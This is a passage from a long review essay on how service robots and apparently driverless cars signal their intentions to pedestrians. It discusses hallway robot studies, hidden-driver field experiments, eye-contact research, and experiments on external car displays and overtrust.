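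This is good evidence that clarity has some value of its own, but it doesn't fully separate clarity from courtesy, because a robot that moves over early both shows which side it is taking and makes room. If a robot stays in the middle of a hallway 2 meters wide, its center is 1 meter from each wall. A person needs perhaps 25 centimeters between her own center and the wall, so she can get at most about 75 centimeters away from the robot's center, however well she understands what it is doing. That is just short of the 0.8 meters that counts as settled. The ranking of the programs held for thresholds from 0.6 to 1 meter, but the robot's position may account for a good deal of the size of the differences. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that complaints about the less successful robots may have been about obstruction as much as unclear intentions.

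The problem is worse with the two adaptive programs, because the robot signals a side by accommodating the person's choice. A better experiment would vary the clarity of the signal and the side independently.

Hart, Mirsky and colleagues (2019), in *Unclogging Our Arteries*, came closer to testing a signal against a convention. Their robot always passed on the left, although people in North America usually keep right. It signaled when the person was 4 meters away and changed lanes at 2.75 meters, a distance chosen so that most people couldn't react in time to the lane change alone. In preliminary tests without a signal, every encounter ended in a conflict, meaning that the robot and the person came within a meter of each other and the robot stopped.

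Adding a blinking turn signal made no difference, and conflicts occurred in all 11 encounters. When a face on a screen turned toward the robot's intended lane, conflicts occurred in 8 of 16. The robot didn't use the face to see, so the face was a separate signal that imitated a human habit. In an earlier study by the same group, people understood the turn signal if they first saw the robot use it while making an ordinary turn, so a signal can override a convention, but only if people know how to read it.

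Hart and colleagues chose the face because people look where they are going. In a busy university building, two of the researchers walked toward passersby, sometimes looking one way before moving the other. A collision, brush or last-moment sidestep occurred in 36 of the 73 encounters where gaze and direction conflicted, compared with 13 of the 43 where they matched. The difference was only just statistically significant.

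Onlookers may care more about conventions than walkers do. In *Overlapping Social Navigation Principles*, Ikeda, Higger and colleagues showed 166 people online four videos of a four-legged robot passing someone in a hallway. In one, the robot kept right, moved at a slow 0.5 meters per second and pointed its arm where it was going. Each of the other three videos removed one of these behaviors. People ranked the complete version best, and keeping right mattered most. But keeping right also shows which side the robot will take, and the researchers note that earlier work used it as a signal of intention. Viewers may have preferred it partly because it made the robot's path clear.

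### Distracted walkers

Pedestrians are often looking at their phones or talking. Goyal and colleagues model this inattention by dividing the costs in the legibility formula by a number, λ. The larger λ is, the less the observer learns from any movement. As λ approaches infinity, the probabilities the observer assigns to the goals become equal.

The robot arm example in effect set λ to 1. If λ is 3 instead, the probability that the observer gives to the correct object when the arm is halfway along its path falls from 0.68 to 0.56 for the straight path and from 0.85 to 0.64 for the bent one. Exaggeration still helps a distracted observer, but the gain shrinks from 0.17 to 0.08.

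Goyal and colleagues nevertheless expected legible motion to help distracted people more. They reasoned that attentive people can help avoid a collision, whereas distracted people would depend more on the robot. They had another 45 people walk the same hallway while listening to a recorded passage through earbuds and answering questions about it on a phone. These participants met three of the robots: social momentum, adaptive side and no signal. The researchers compared them with the undistracted participants from the first study.

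Distraction roughly doubled the mental demand people reported and slowed their average walking speed from 1.11 to 0.96 meters per second. But the results did not support the hypothesis, because the researchers found no evidence that distraction changed the effect of any program on any measure.

The benefits in people's movements persisted. Conflicts were settled 2.35 seconds before closest approach with social momentum, 1.78 seconds with the adaptive side and 0.81 seconds without a signal. People also walked more smoothly beside the social-momentum robot than beside the one without a signal. But their ratings of the robots no longer differed significantly. Distracted people may respond to a robot's movement without forming much of an opinion about it, so a designer who relied only on questionnaires could miss a real benefit.

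Social momentum's advantage looked larger among faster walkers, but the test of whether walking speed and distraction together changed the effect was not significant. The study also compared different groups of people, which makes a modest effect of distraction harder to detect.

The timing of a robot's signals may matter as well as their content. Taylor (2024), in *Goal-Expressive Movement for Social Navigation*, had 32 people watch a robot move among six goals, with and without a distracting task. When the robot first had to cross an area where any movement would be ambiguous, paths designed to become legible later kept people confident of the goal for longer than paths designed to be legible from the start. This held whether or not people were distracted. The usual legibility score emphasizes the beginning of a movement, which is a poor choice if the beginning can't convey much.

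### Body language, lights and words

A robot can also lean, light up, display text or speak. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) compared these signals on Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot. They made 78 short videos of the robot at a crosswalk, turning, passing someone or starting to move. In some, it leaned or pointed its arm in the direction of a turn, or bowed, crouched or sat to show it was yielding. In others, it used lights, text or a synthetic voice, or combined signals that agreed or conflicted. Each of 210 people watched ten videos and predicted what the robot would do next by choosing one of six answers, including "other".

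| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | about 14% |
| Body movement | about 44% |
| Lights | about 58% |
| Voice | about 82% |
| Text | about 88% |

Without a signal, people did about as well as if they had picked one of the six answers at random, but they were still fairly confident, at 4.7 on a scale from 1 to 7. Body movement tripled their accuracy but lowered their confidence to 4.2, perhaps because it made them realize there was something to interpret. Text and voice raised confidence above 5.5. Combining signals that agreed didn't make people more accurate than a single explicit signal did. Trust in the robot didn't differ significantly between conditions.

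The success of text and voice is unsurprising, since phrases such as "turning left" nearly repeated one of the possible answers, while the body movements were not optimized for legibility. The comparison shows that words are clearer than improvised gestures, but not how they compare with a well-planned path like the ones in the hallway study.

Designers must also decide whether a robot that speaks should tell people what to do or say what it will do itself. *A Service Robot's Guide to Interacting with Busy Customers* (2025) describes a hallway experiment by Bautista and colleagues in which newcomers strongly preferred instructions, such as a request to keep moving forward. People with more experience preferred the robot to say what it would do, such as move out of the way, which they found less intrusive.

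Videos probably make signals look more effective than they are. In *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026) showed the same robot messages to 97 people online and to 139 visitors at a science museum in Munich. On average, people interpreted 65% of the messages correctly online but only 35% in the museum, and the drop was largest for lights. Overall, 77% of responses correctly identified an upcoming turn when a small humanoid mounted on the robot spoke, pointed and turned its head, compared with 33% when a yellow light swept along the base. The light imitated a car's turn signal, but people didn't necessarily read it that way on an indoor robot.

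### From the laboratory to the warehouse

Goyal and colleagues ran their hallway experiments in a laboratory, with one person at a time and a robot moving at less than a third of normal walking speed. A slow robot gives people time to recover from a wrong guess and may be safer to ignore. In a crowd, a sidestep that is clear to one person may block another. The researchers are now moving their system to an academic building to study more natural encounters, including crowds.

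Ross Knepper, one of the developers of social momentum, later studied what warehouse workers at Amazon want from the robots they work beside every day. For Fraune and Knepper's *But Where Are You Going?!*, one of the two researchers worked a shift moving carts among human workers. The carts were nearly as wide as most of the walkways. Workers had very little bias toward passing on the right, so a robot programmed to keep right would have followed a convention they didn't use. They passed wherever poles and pallets left room, and whoever could maneuver more easily gave way. The passing side became clear at a distance of about 3 meters in cluttered areas and as much as 15 meters in open ones.

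Fraune and Knepper also had 20 workers and managers act out encounters, with some playing robots. Participants wanted to know each robot's destination, and one suggested a sign on its back with the number of the chute it was headed for. This finding is compatible with the hallway study because, in a building with many aisles, a worker who knows the robot's destination can tell whether it will turn off before they have to pass each other.

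The people playing robots waved or used imaginary blinkers to show which side they would take, and none exaggerated their movements. They also recommended that robots travel off-center in the aisles, so that the side to pass on would be obvious from the start. This has much the same effect as the fixed-side robot's early sidestep, without a special maneuver at each encounter.

Most of these workers initially assumed that the robots couldn't adapt to people, and were happy to work around them as long as they moved consistently. The workers asked for the right of way only after the researchers suggested that robots might become smarter. Consistency and giving way can conflict, because a robot that adapts to each person is harder to predict from one encounter to the next. Fraune and Knepper had not yet tested the suggestions on real robots, and caution that people may dislike some of the behavior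 they asked for once they experience it.

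## Cars that appear to have no driver

The US Department of Transportation advises pedestrians to make eye contact with approaching drivers to make sure the drivers have seen them. If pedestrians depend on eye contact, they are likely to hesitate in front of a car with an empty driver's seat, walk around it or misjudge what it is about to do.

### A driver dressed as a seat

*Ghost Driver* (Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues, 2016) studied a car that appeared to have no driver at Stanford University. California still required a human in the driver's seat of any self-driving car on its public roads, so the researchers borrowed an idea from a YouTube prank video and hid the driver in a car seat costume. It was a seat-shaped frame of wire mesh and papier-mâché under an ordinary seat cover. The driver looked out through thin black fabric and steered with black-gloved hands on the bottom of the wheel.

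The researchers made a Volkswagen look autonomous by fitting it with a laser scanner, radars, cameras and stickers that read "Stanford Autonomous Car". A coordinator radioed the driver when somebody was walking toward the crosswalk, so that the car and the pedestrian would arrive together. Four cameras filmed the pedestrians, who had not been warned, and interviewers then approached them.

The method works well for studying first reactions. People meet the car on the way to lunch or a lecture, with their phones and their friends, and as far as they know, it could hit them. The method is less suited to studying automation, because a person is still driving. Rothenbücher and colleagues had only anecdotes about how self-driving cars drove, such as that they were slow. Researchers also can't ethically stage a near miss to see how people cope.

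Researchers who hide a car's driver also need to know who noticed that the driver seemed to be missing. In *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (Berge, de Winter and colleagues, 2024), 37 cyclists rode past a slow car four times without being told anything about it. On two of the passes, the driver was disguised as a car seat. Only 30% of the cyclists mentioned the missing driver afterwards. On four more passes, they were asked to look for a driver, and they correctly said whether they could see one 93% of the time. People can tell at close range that a driver's seat looks empty, but many don't check unless they are asked to.

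People can also miss a driver who is there. Berge and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 79% of participants correctly said that a car had no driver, but only 52% recognized a driver when there was one, presumably because of glare on the windshield. Some people who report an empty seat may have been unable to see into the car.

### Stanford and the Netherlands

The Stanford researchers filmed 49 people where a parking lot exit crosses a sidewalk, and 18 at a traffic circle popular with cyclists. Of the 30 people they interviewed, 24 had noticed that there was no driver and 26 (87%) thought the car was driving itself. At least two people thought so without noticing that there was no driver, so they were probably judging partly by the car's stickers and sensors.

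Only two of the 67 people clearly avoided passing in front of the car. Both encountered it on the second day, when the hidden driver approached faster, braked later and, after stopping, briefly moved off again just as the pedestrian was about to cross. The two looked for a driver to clear up the confusion, then walked around the car. Others slowed down or stopped, including one who said that "while I was trying to cross it intended to start, so I stopped". The empty seat alone had caused little trouble, but people had taken the stop to mean that the car was yielding, and then it moved again.

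But people were forgiving. Of the 22 who answered whether the car had done what they expected, 19 said yes. One pedestrian, who was upset that the car had crept forward, said a human driver would have provoked a much worse reaction.

Rothenbücher and colleagues conclude that designers can expect most pedestrians to behave normally around driverless cars, and may not need to add a robotic face or special lights. This is a lot to conclude from their evidence. They judged "normal" from the paths people walked, and had no comparison group who met the same car with a visible driver. Pedestrians at the parking lot also had the right of way, so they had good reason to expect the car to stop whether or not it had a driver. The study also took place on a campus in Silicon Valley, where people may be unusually comfortable with new technology.

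Li, Currano and colleagues (2020), in *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors*, repeated the experiment with 130 people in the Netherlands and found that pedestrians did change their behavior around a hidden-driver car. Compared with people walking alone, groups looked at an ordinary car for less time but at the apparently driverless car for longer.

Friends walking together may normally rely on each other to do some of the watching, or be busy talking. A car with nobody in it gives them something to talk about. If that is why they look at it for a long time, their looks partly reflect curiosity, and researchers shouldn't use them to measure how hard people find the car to read.

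In an online study, Li and colleagues showed 101 people videos of hidden-driver cars. A smaller share of them believed the cars were automated than of people who encountered such cars in the street, and noticing that no driver was visible was the only significant predictor of belief. This could be consistent with the Stanford result, because stickers and sensors may work mainly by getting people to look at the driver's seat.

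### A smiling car in Nottingham

Large, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *On face value*, used the same disguise to test whether a display could stand in for the missing driver. They drove a Nissan Leaf around the University of Nottingham on a route with three zebra crossings and one unmarked crossing point. The driver braked gently and gave way to everyone who wanted to cross. A second researcher sat in plain view in the back, like a passenger in a robotaxi, and switched the display to its yielding message as the car began to brake. The car used one of three displays, or none:

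- The face was on an LED panel at the front of the hood. Its eyes moved from side to side and stopped in the direction of a waiting pedestrian. Then it smiled, and a speech bubble read "I am giving way".
- The moving light was a single "eye" on an LED strip above the windshield. It swept from side to side, shrank when the researcher spotted a pedestrian, and blinked to show that the car was yielding.
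- The car symbol was on the front panel with the words "giving way". The light on the strip showed which side the pedestrian was on.

The researchers analyzed video of 520 pedestrians and collected 64 survey responses. They ran each display for about the same length of time, but more than half of the pedestrians on video happened to encounter the face display.

| | Face | Moving light | Car symbol | No display |
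|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians on video | 276 | 74 | 71 | 99 |
| Average length of a glance | 2.9 s | 1.9 s | 2.3 s | 1.9 s |
| Pedestrians who gestured | 9% | 22% | 18% | 9% |
| Survey: confident of the meaning | 15 of 23 | 4 of 18 | 16 of 23 | – |
| Survey: trusted the message | 12 of 23 | 5 of 18 | 16 of 23 | – |

The face drew the most attention and made some people smile or laugh. The evidence that it earned more trust is much weaker. Large and colleagues write that it received the highest ratings for clarity, confidence and trust, but in their counts of positive answers it led only on clarity, by 15 people to 14, and more people trusted the car symbol.

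Both of these displays spelled out their message in words, in a conspicuous place. The moving light had no words and sat higher up, and 15 of the 18 people who rated it found it unclear. *I, AV* (Large, Hallewell and colleagues, 2023) explains that the designers also made the light blink "I, AV" in Morse code, which pedestrians were unlikely to work out while crossing a road. The displays differed in wording, position and complexity as well as in how human they looked, so the study can't show that a human-like design helps.

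The displays had little effect on how people crossed. In every condition, more than 80% kept a steady pace, and only four people in the video walked behind the car instead of in front of it. People did take longer to cross in front of the face, averaging 8.5 seconds, compared with 8.0 for the car symbol and 7.6 with no display. Whatever the reason, this is a drawback because it keeps them in the road longer. Large and colleagues attribute it to curiosity, which is plausible, since some pedestrians paused to take photographs. They did not record the car's speed or braking, so differences in how it approached could also have contributed.

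The survey helps explain why the displays mattered so little. Of 43 respondents who had been waiting to cross, only 17 had noticed the display before deciding, and only 10 said it had influenced them. When the researchers asked what information had mattered most, four fifths of the answers were about the car's speed, distance or position. But when they asked what a future driverless car should communicate, most answers involved a separate signal, such as a gesture, a light or a sound.

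Sixty-three pedestrians gestured at the car, 47 of them apparently to say thank you. The car drew no more gestures when it displayed a face than when it had no display, although the face should have drawn the most if it encouraged people to treat the car as a person. Large and colleagues nevertheless take the gestures as support for human-like displays.

Some of the thanks may also have been meant for a human driver. Only 33 of the 64 survey respondents said they believed the car was driving itself, and another 20 were unsure. The researchers combine these two groups when they report that the disguise worked on more than 80% of respondents. Stanford's figure of 87% includes only people who believed the car was driving itself. Nottingham's car had no fake sensors or stickers saying it was autonomous, which may explain part of the difference.

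### Whether pedestrians need eye contact

AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues (2019) surveyed 357 people online for *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers*. At a crosswalk without traffic lights, 66% said they try to make eye contact with the driver, and 79% believed that pedestrians can see through a windshield well enough to do so.

The researchers then tested whether participants could see a driver through the windshield and tell where the driver was looking. They photographed a car from 5 to 30 meters away in nine kinds of light, including glare, shade and night. Half of the participants were asked whether there was a driver, and the other half whether the driver was looking ahead or at the camera. At 25 meters, about 90% of the answers to the first question were "I can't see". For the second question, the figure was 60% at 5 meters and 91% at 15 meters. When participants did think they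 could see where the driver was looking, they were right only 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. After the test, the share who believed people can make eye contact through a windshield fell to 53%.

A car moving at a steady 25 miles per hour covers 15 meters in 1.3 seconds. AlAdawy and colleagues calculate that more than 99% of pedestrians would have begun to cross before they could see the driver of such a car. They conclude that people decide to cross based on the car's movement and later attribute that decision to a look they never received.

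That argument is strong for a car approaching at normal speed, but weaker for one that has stopped or nearly stopped, because the pedestrian may then have several seconds to look at a driver only a few meters away. A photograph also can't test a nod, a turn of the head or a wave, which are easier to see than the direction of the driver's eyes.

*Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) reports how often drivers and pedestrians signalled to each other in 701 observed encounters at six places in Leeds, Athens and Munich. Drivers flashed their lights twice in total and never honked. About 4% of drivers and 6% of pedestrians made a hand gesture. The observers had planned to record eye contact too, but gave up after a trial run because they couldn't tell when it had happened.

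The researchers also questioned some of the pedestrians right after they crossed. Only 27% said they had used eye contact to show that they wanted to cross, whereas 66% of those surveyed by AlAdawy and colleagues said they usually try to. The two surveys asked different people about different situations, but the gap is consistent with people overestimating how often they rely on the driver. De Winter, Bazilinskyy and colleagues had 36 pedestrians wear eye-tracking glasses in a parking garage, where cars are slow and close. Even there, the pedestrians gave just 3.2% of their attention to the drivers of approaching cars.

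A wave that occurs in only one encounter out of 25 can still matter, though, because it may occur mostly in the encounters that would otherwise go wrong. Lee and colleagues observed six places, all on roads with a speed limit of 50 kilometers per hour. Drivers had priority at five of them, so pedestrians could often wait for a gap. The researchers expect more explicit communication on slower roads and in deadlocks, where somebody has to give way. The four-way stop is a deadlock of this kind.

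The hidden-driver studies test more directly whether pedestrians need eye contact. Nearly everyone still crossed, which is good evidence that people don't need to see a driver when a car is clearly slowing down where they expect it to stop. On the second day at Stanford, which was a harder test, people did search for a driver once the car's movement stopped making sense. This fits a suggestion that AlAdawy and colleagues report from earlier research, that pedestrians seek eye contact mainly when a car does something unexpected. When that happens, a driverless car without a display can reassure them only by what it does next.

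AlAdawy and colleagues describe an experiment in which a right-hand-drive car had a dummy steering wheel on the left, so that the person sitting there looked like the driver. Many pedestrians said they would not cross in front of a driverless car because nothing would confirm that it had seen them, and most were willing to cross when the supposed driver made eye contact. Rothenbücher and colleagues worry that pedestrians will see somebody in the driver's seat of a self-driving car and wrongly assume that she is in control. Her eye contact would then be unrelated to what the car will do.

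Pedestrians can also use eye contact to influence a driver. AlAdawy and colleagues cite a field experiment in which significantly more drivers stopped when a pedestrian looked them in the eye than when the pedestrian looked above the driver's head. Rothenbücher and colleagues argue that pedestrians don't need eye contact for this purpose when there is no driver, since a machine has no moods to influence and "we do not need to give robots the look". They are right only if the car yields reliably without it. Otherwise, pedestrians lose a way to make a reluctant driver stop and have nothing to replace it.

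### When the novelty wears off

Almost everyone in these studies was encountering a car without a visible driver for the first time. At Stanford, people filmed the car and posted about it on social media. In *Ghost Busting*, Large, Hallewell and colleagues quote a pedestrian in Nottingham: "mostly just shocked, so I stopped and observed".

Novelty could distort the results in both directions. It makes people stare and linger, so a new car may seem harder to deal with than it is. But it also makes them patient with bad driving, and they may be less patient the twentieth time a car lurches toward them. Hesitation is also hard to measure. Large and colleagues point out that someone who decides while walking toward the crossing shows no delay, unlike someone already standing at the curb.

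People who live among real driverless taxis are a better guide to which reactions last. *It's just another car driving* (Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 52 residents of US cities where such cars operate, all of whom had encountered them. Despite the title, many did not treat them as ordinary cars. The most common reactions were being more cautious, letting the car pass, and waving or gawking at it. At least some residents were evidently still curious after their first encounter.

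Eye contact was also the most common form of communication they described with the people in these cars, and some sought it even when nobody was there. This suggests that they sought it more out of habit than to get information. Habit would also explain why people in Nottingham waved at an apparently empty seat.

Other residents had learned to take advantage of the cars by cutting them off, slowing them down or crossing recklessly in front of them. As at the four-way stop, people benefit from going first when they are sure the other car will wait, as they are with a car known for its caution. Some people start testing this at once. Large and colleagues mention earlier hidden-driver studies in which pedestrians played with the car to try out its sensors, or harassed it. A car that makes it perfectly clear that it will yield may therefore have to yield more often than a human driver would.

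The interviews by Nordhoff and colleagues relied on what people remembered, and the windshield experiment shows how wrong people can be about where they get their information. Nine of the 52 participants came from a Reddit forum about self-driving cars or through its members, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. Some of the experiences involved cars with a human operator, including Teslas whose drivers were supposed to be paying attention. A single interview also can't show how a person's reactions have changed, so researchers would have to film the same pedestrians at their first encounter with a driverless taxi and again months later.

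Lasting caution may also come more from experience than from novelty. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) describes how the journalist Geoffrey Fowler would step onto a marked crosswalk in San Francisco, look at the approaching taxi and wait to see whether it would stop. In one week, he recorded more than a dozen that didn't.

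## Lights and displays that tell pedestrians what a car will do

It is dangerous for pedestrians to step into the road before they know whether a driverless car will stop. An external display could show them while they are still on the curb, as long as they notice it and it is accurate. Researchers have tested many of these displays and still disagree about whether pedestrians need them.

### Describing the car or instructing the pedestrian

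Most designs put a screen or lights on the body of the car. Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026), in *eHMI for All*, also list faces, animal-like features, images projected onto the road and messages on a pedestrian's phone. Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019), in *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, describe two concept cars. Semcon's Smiling Car displays a smile on its front grille, and the Mercedes F 015 projects a crosswalk onto the road. *Designing for Projection-based Communication between Autonomous Vehicles and Pedestrians* (2024) points out that people can see an ordinary screen only from certain positions, which gives projection an advantage. Sound can reach people who don't see these signals. Colley and colleagues cite earlier research in which people with visual impairments preferred clear speech.

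A designer also has to choose between describing what the car is doing ("stopping") and telling the pedestrian what to do ("walk"). An instruction is easier to act on, but it implies that crossing is safe, and a driver in the next lane may not stop. A description leaves the pedestrian to judge whether it is safe to cross.

Holländer and colleagues mention research in which some people took a car's signal as an instruction to cross and others took it as a statement of the car's own intention. A green lamp on the front of a car, for example, could mean that the pedestrian may go or that the car is going.

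Colley and colleagues chose a slowly pulsing band of cyan light, partly because it doesn't look like an instruction and people can understand it without reading. Cyan also has no established meaning in traffic. Some participants asked for amber or red because they would be easier to see, but those colors already signal turning and braking.

Text is clearer but takes up a lot of room. Clamann (2017), in *Did It See Me?*, calculates that letters must be 6 inches tall for people to read them from 100 feet (30 meters) away, which makes "Safe to Cross" 47 inches wide. The US manual for road signs requires 9-inch letters, which would make the message about 70 inches wide, nearly the width of a car. Clamann adds that moving displays would need to be larger still.

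### Pedestrians who didn't use the display

Clamann's team tested two displays on a van that appeared to have no driver. One advised pedestrians with a "walk" or "don't walk" symbol, and the other gave information about the van. Although 76% of participants said they had seen the display, only 12% said they had used it to decide when to cross. When the researchers asked what information had mattered most, 56% mentioned the van's distance, 46% its speed, 24% the amount of traffic and 4% the display (some people evidently gave more than one answer). The displays made no significant difference to how long people took to decide.

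The Nottingham road study found much the same, so this result doesn't depend on one van or one design. It is the main argument against displays, because if people already decide by watching how a car moves, a display gives them little except another thing to look at, which can also go wrong.

But 46% of Clamann's participants said a display made the decision easier. Supporters of displays argue that averages over ordinary encounters are a poor test, because a display should help most when the car's movement is ambiguous. Colley and colleagues note that a car that starts to slow down may be yielding, approaching cautiously or unsure what to do.

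### The first seconds of braking

This ambiguity can last through the first second of braking. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues, 2020), a virtual car traveling at 30 miles per hour began to brake 43 meters from the pedestrian and stopped 3 meters short of her, slowing by a steady 2.24 meters per second each second. After one second of braking, the car was only 1.1 meters behind where it would have been at constant speed, and after two seconds it was 4.5 meters behind. Someone looking at the car almost head-on could easily miss a difference of 1.1 meters, whereas a bright light would be hard to miss.

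Kaleefathullah and colleagues built on an earlier virtual-reality experiment in which 28 people held down a button for as long as they felt safe to cross. Cars approached at 50 kilometers per hour, and the few that yielded began to brake 35 meters away. Each car had a colored lamp, a moving bar of light, a smiley, the word "WALK" or no display.

When a yielding car was 20 meters away, between one and five of the 28 people felt safe if the car had no display or its display had only just changed. Between 11 and 20 felt safe if the display had changed earlier, when the car was 35 or 50 meters away. The benefit was smaller over the whole encounter, because everyone could eventually see that the car had stopped. People felt safe for about 75% of the time with a display and 65% without one.

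People understood the word "WALK" from the first encounter but had to learn what the other displays meant. After nine encounters the difference had largely disappeared. On average, people still preferred the smiley to the text. However, they were only pressing a button, and might have been more careful if they had been about to walk.

Dey, Matviienko and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating the intention of an automated vehicle to pedestrians*, tested display messages with different ways of driving. The display helped most when the car was too slow to be an obvious threat but fast enough to leave people unsure whether it would stop. This supports the argument that displays are useful in ambiguous moments and explains why Clamann's participants, who could judge the van's distance and speed, rarely needed one.

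### Braking earlier instead

A carmaker could instead reduce the ambiguity by changing how the car brakes. In *The Interaction Effects of Autonomous Vehicle Deceleration Style and eHMI Presence*, 23 people watched videos of a car slowing down in three different ways and swiped on a tablet to show how willing they were to cross. Harder braking made them less willing. A text display partly made up for this, but the carmaker could have addressed the problem directly by making the car brake more gently.

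When a car brakes well, people can tell that it is yielding without a light or display. In *Hello, is it me you're stopping for?* (2024), 30 people wearing virtual-reality headsets could tell from how a car slowed down whether it was yielding to them, and they crossed more often when it was.

Suppose the car in the earlier example begins to brake 60 meters away instead of 43, but stops in the same place. By the time it is 43 meters away, where the original car starts to brake, it has already slowed from 30 to 25 miles per hour. The car that brakes early reaches the stopping point about 1.3 seconds later than the original. Like the robot arm's wide swing, early braking is a little less efficient but makes the intention clear sooner. A car could also stop well short of the crosswalk.

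But a car can't always brake early to show that it will yield. If a pedestrian reaches the curb when the car is only 30 meters away, the car can't have started yielding to them at 60 meters. And once both have stopped, the car can no longer show its intentions by braking.

### When the display is wrong

To find out what people do when a display is wrong, Holländer and colleagues had 18 people approach a virtual road 12 times. A green figure on the oncoming car meant that it would stop, and a yellow hand meant that it would not. For half of the participants, the symbol was wrong in the ninth trial. None of these nine people crossed in that trial, whether they saw a yellow hand on a car that stopped or a green figure on a car that kept going. They waited if either the display or the car's movement suggested danger.

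This looks more like caution than overtrust. The researchers worry about overtrust because trust in the display fell in the ninth trial but recovered in the tenth, and because seven of the nine said afterwards that the car had behaved as expected. Participants also trusted the display more than the car itself, with average ratings of 4.29 and 3.79 out of 5.

Holländer and colleagues also report that the two groups differed significantly in how safe they felt, and attribute this to the malfunction. But over the 12 trials, the people who saw the wrong symbol felt safer than those who didn't (4.31 versus 3.88). With nine people in each group, the groups may have differed from the start.

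Kaleefathullah and colleagues found much stronger evidence of overtrust. Their 60 participants each did 50 trials, walking across a single-lane road projected around them in a large room at the University of Leeds. A band of white light around the car pulsed when it was going to yield, starting one second before it braked for some participants and one second after for the others. In trials 37 and 50, the band lit up but the car kept going at 30 miles per hour.

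The researchers excluded seven people who had often walked in front of cars that weren't yielding. Of the remaining 53, about 35% walked onto the road the first time the light was wrong. Some were more than a meter into the lane when the simulated car arrived, so it hit them.

They had some reason to trust the light, because it had been right at least 18 times in a row and the researchers had told them what it meant. By a standard rule of thumb, a signal that has been right 18 times out of 18 has about a 95% chance of being right the next time. That would be enough for the driver in the first four-way stop example, but it is far too low for a pedestrian stepping in front of a moving car.

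They also had little time to check. The light came on when the car was 38 meters away, which left 2.8 seconds. Crossing a lane that wide takes about 3 seconds at a normal walking pace, so even someone who set off immediately would still have been on the road when the car arrived. In the experiment by Holländer and colleagues, the car was slower, and people had 4.7 seconds and had seen only eight correct displays. Both differences probably made them more careful.

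Dey and colleagues concluded that pedestrians "do not blindly trust" a display, because they rely on the car's movement when the two conflict. Most of the people in Leeds did the same. But a display is still dangerous if a third of people follow it into the path of a car.

Kaleefathullah and colleagues expected the early light to be more dangerous, because people who got used to it had learned to act before the car slowed down. In the first failure, there was no significant difference between the groups. In the second, some people in the late-light group walked onto the road, but nobody in the early-light group did. The researchers suggest that the early-light group had learned from the first failure to wait until the car was actually braking.

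The experiment may overstate the danger, because nobody could get hurt and people couldn't hear the car. The researchers had also made the light brighter after people overlooked it in pilot tests. Designers need people to notice a display, but making it harder to miss also makes it easier to follow without looking at the car.

### One signal, several people

A display can mislead a pedestrian even when it works properly. Kaleefathullah and colleagues point out that a car's display might light up because the car is stopping for somebody else.

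Suppose two pedestrians are waiting to cross, 33 and 43 meters ahead of a car. If the car turns on its stopping light and stops for the nearer pedestrian, both can cross safely. But if it is stopping for the farther one, the nearer one sees the same light and may step out in front of the car. A light that means only "I am going to stop" can therefore mislead anyone the car will pass before it stops.

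The nearer pedestrian can't easily tell from the braking which of them the car is stopping for either. To stop 3 meters short of her, the car has to slow by 3.0 meters per second every second, compared with 2.2 to stop 3 meters short of the other person. After one second of braking, the car's position in the two cases differs by less than 40 centimeters. A human driver can look or wave toward one person, though people may not see this through the windshield. A projected crosswalk like the one on the Mercedes concept car might work better, because it could show both that the car will stop and where.

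Words alone don't solve the problem. "WALK" is worse than "stopping" here, because everyone who can read it may take it as permission to cross. But the nearer pedestrian could also misunderstand "stopping" unless the display made clear where the car would stop.

### Pedestrians, drivers and cyclists

Other drivers and cyclists can see a car's display too. Colley and colleagues tested whether one design would work for pedestrians, drivers and cyclists. Their 40 participants, aged 21 to 30, took turns in each role in virtual reality, using a real steering wheel and a stationary bicycle. They met self-driving cars with and without the cyan light band.

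Pedestrians waited to cross a two-lane road. Cyclists rode straight ahead while a car was about to turn across their path. Drivers reached an intersection without signs or signals where, under German rules, each of three cars had to give way to one of the others. The right-of-way rules couldn't resolve this deadlock, just as they couldn't at the four-way stop with four cars.

| | Without the light | With the light |
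|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety (−3 to 3) | 0.64 | 1.62 |
| Trust (1–5) | 2.97 | 3.72 |
| Mental demand (1–20) | 10.24 | 7.81 |
| Drivers' time before entering the intersection | 15.1 s | 13.8 s |
| Cyclists' time before entering the intersection | 18.8 s | 20.2 s |

Across the three roles, people felt safer, trusted the cars more and found the task less demanding with the light. Their behavior changed less. Drivers entered the intersection 1.3 seconds sooner, which is some of the best evidence that a display can help break a deadlock. Cyclists took 1.4 seconds longer, and pedestrians' times didn't change significantly. The cyclists may have taken longer because they were looking at the light, since they looked at the cars more when the cars had it in two of the three traffic conditions.

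Colley and colleagues conclude that one design can serve everyone, and hope this will encourage regulators to adopt a common standard. A common standard would make signals easier to learn. But every self-driving car that signaled to a participant yielded to them, so participants had no chance to trust the light too much. Each scenario also had only one encounter that mattered. The researchers added bystanders and crossing cyclists as distractions, but didn't test what happens when two people both think the light is meant for them.

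The experiment also can't show that people understand the light without being taught. The researchers write that they didn't explain its meaning, but the instructions in their appendix told participants that the strip would blink "as soon as the vehicle intends to let you cross".

Some participants complained that the signal came too late, when the car had almost stopped. Colley and colleagues therefore recommend a signal 3 to 5 seconds before the car would arrive. At 50 kilometers per hour, the car would then be 42 to 69 meters away, too far for people to read Clamann's 6-inch letters. A light band would be visible at that distance, but pedestrians would have to know what it meant. Signaling earlier also leaves more time for the car's plan to change after it has signaled that it will stop.

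### A display that responds to the pedestrian

Many encounters need no message. Sun, Shi and colleagues designed a display that lights up only if the car and the pedestrian seem to disagree about who should go first (*External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition*, 2025).

Their software begins with the point where the two paths cross. Suppose the car will get there in T seconds, and the pedestrian is d meters away from it, walking at speed v. To arrive at the same moment as the car, she would need an acceleration of:

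a = 2(d − vT) / T²

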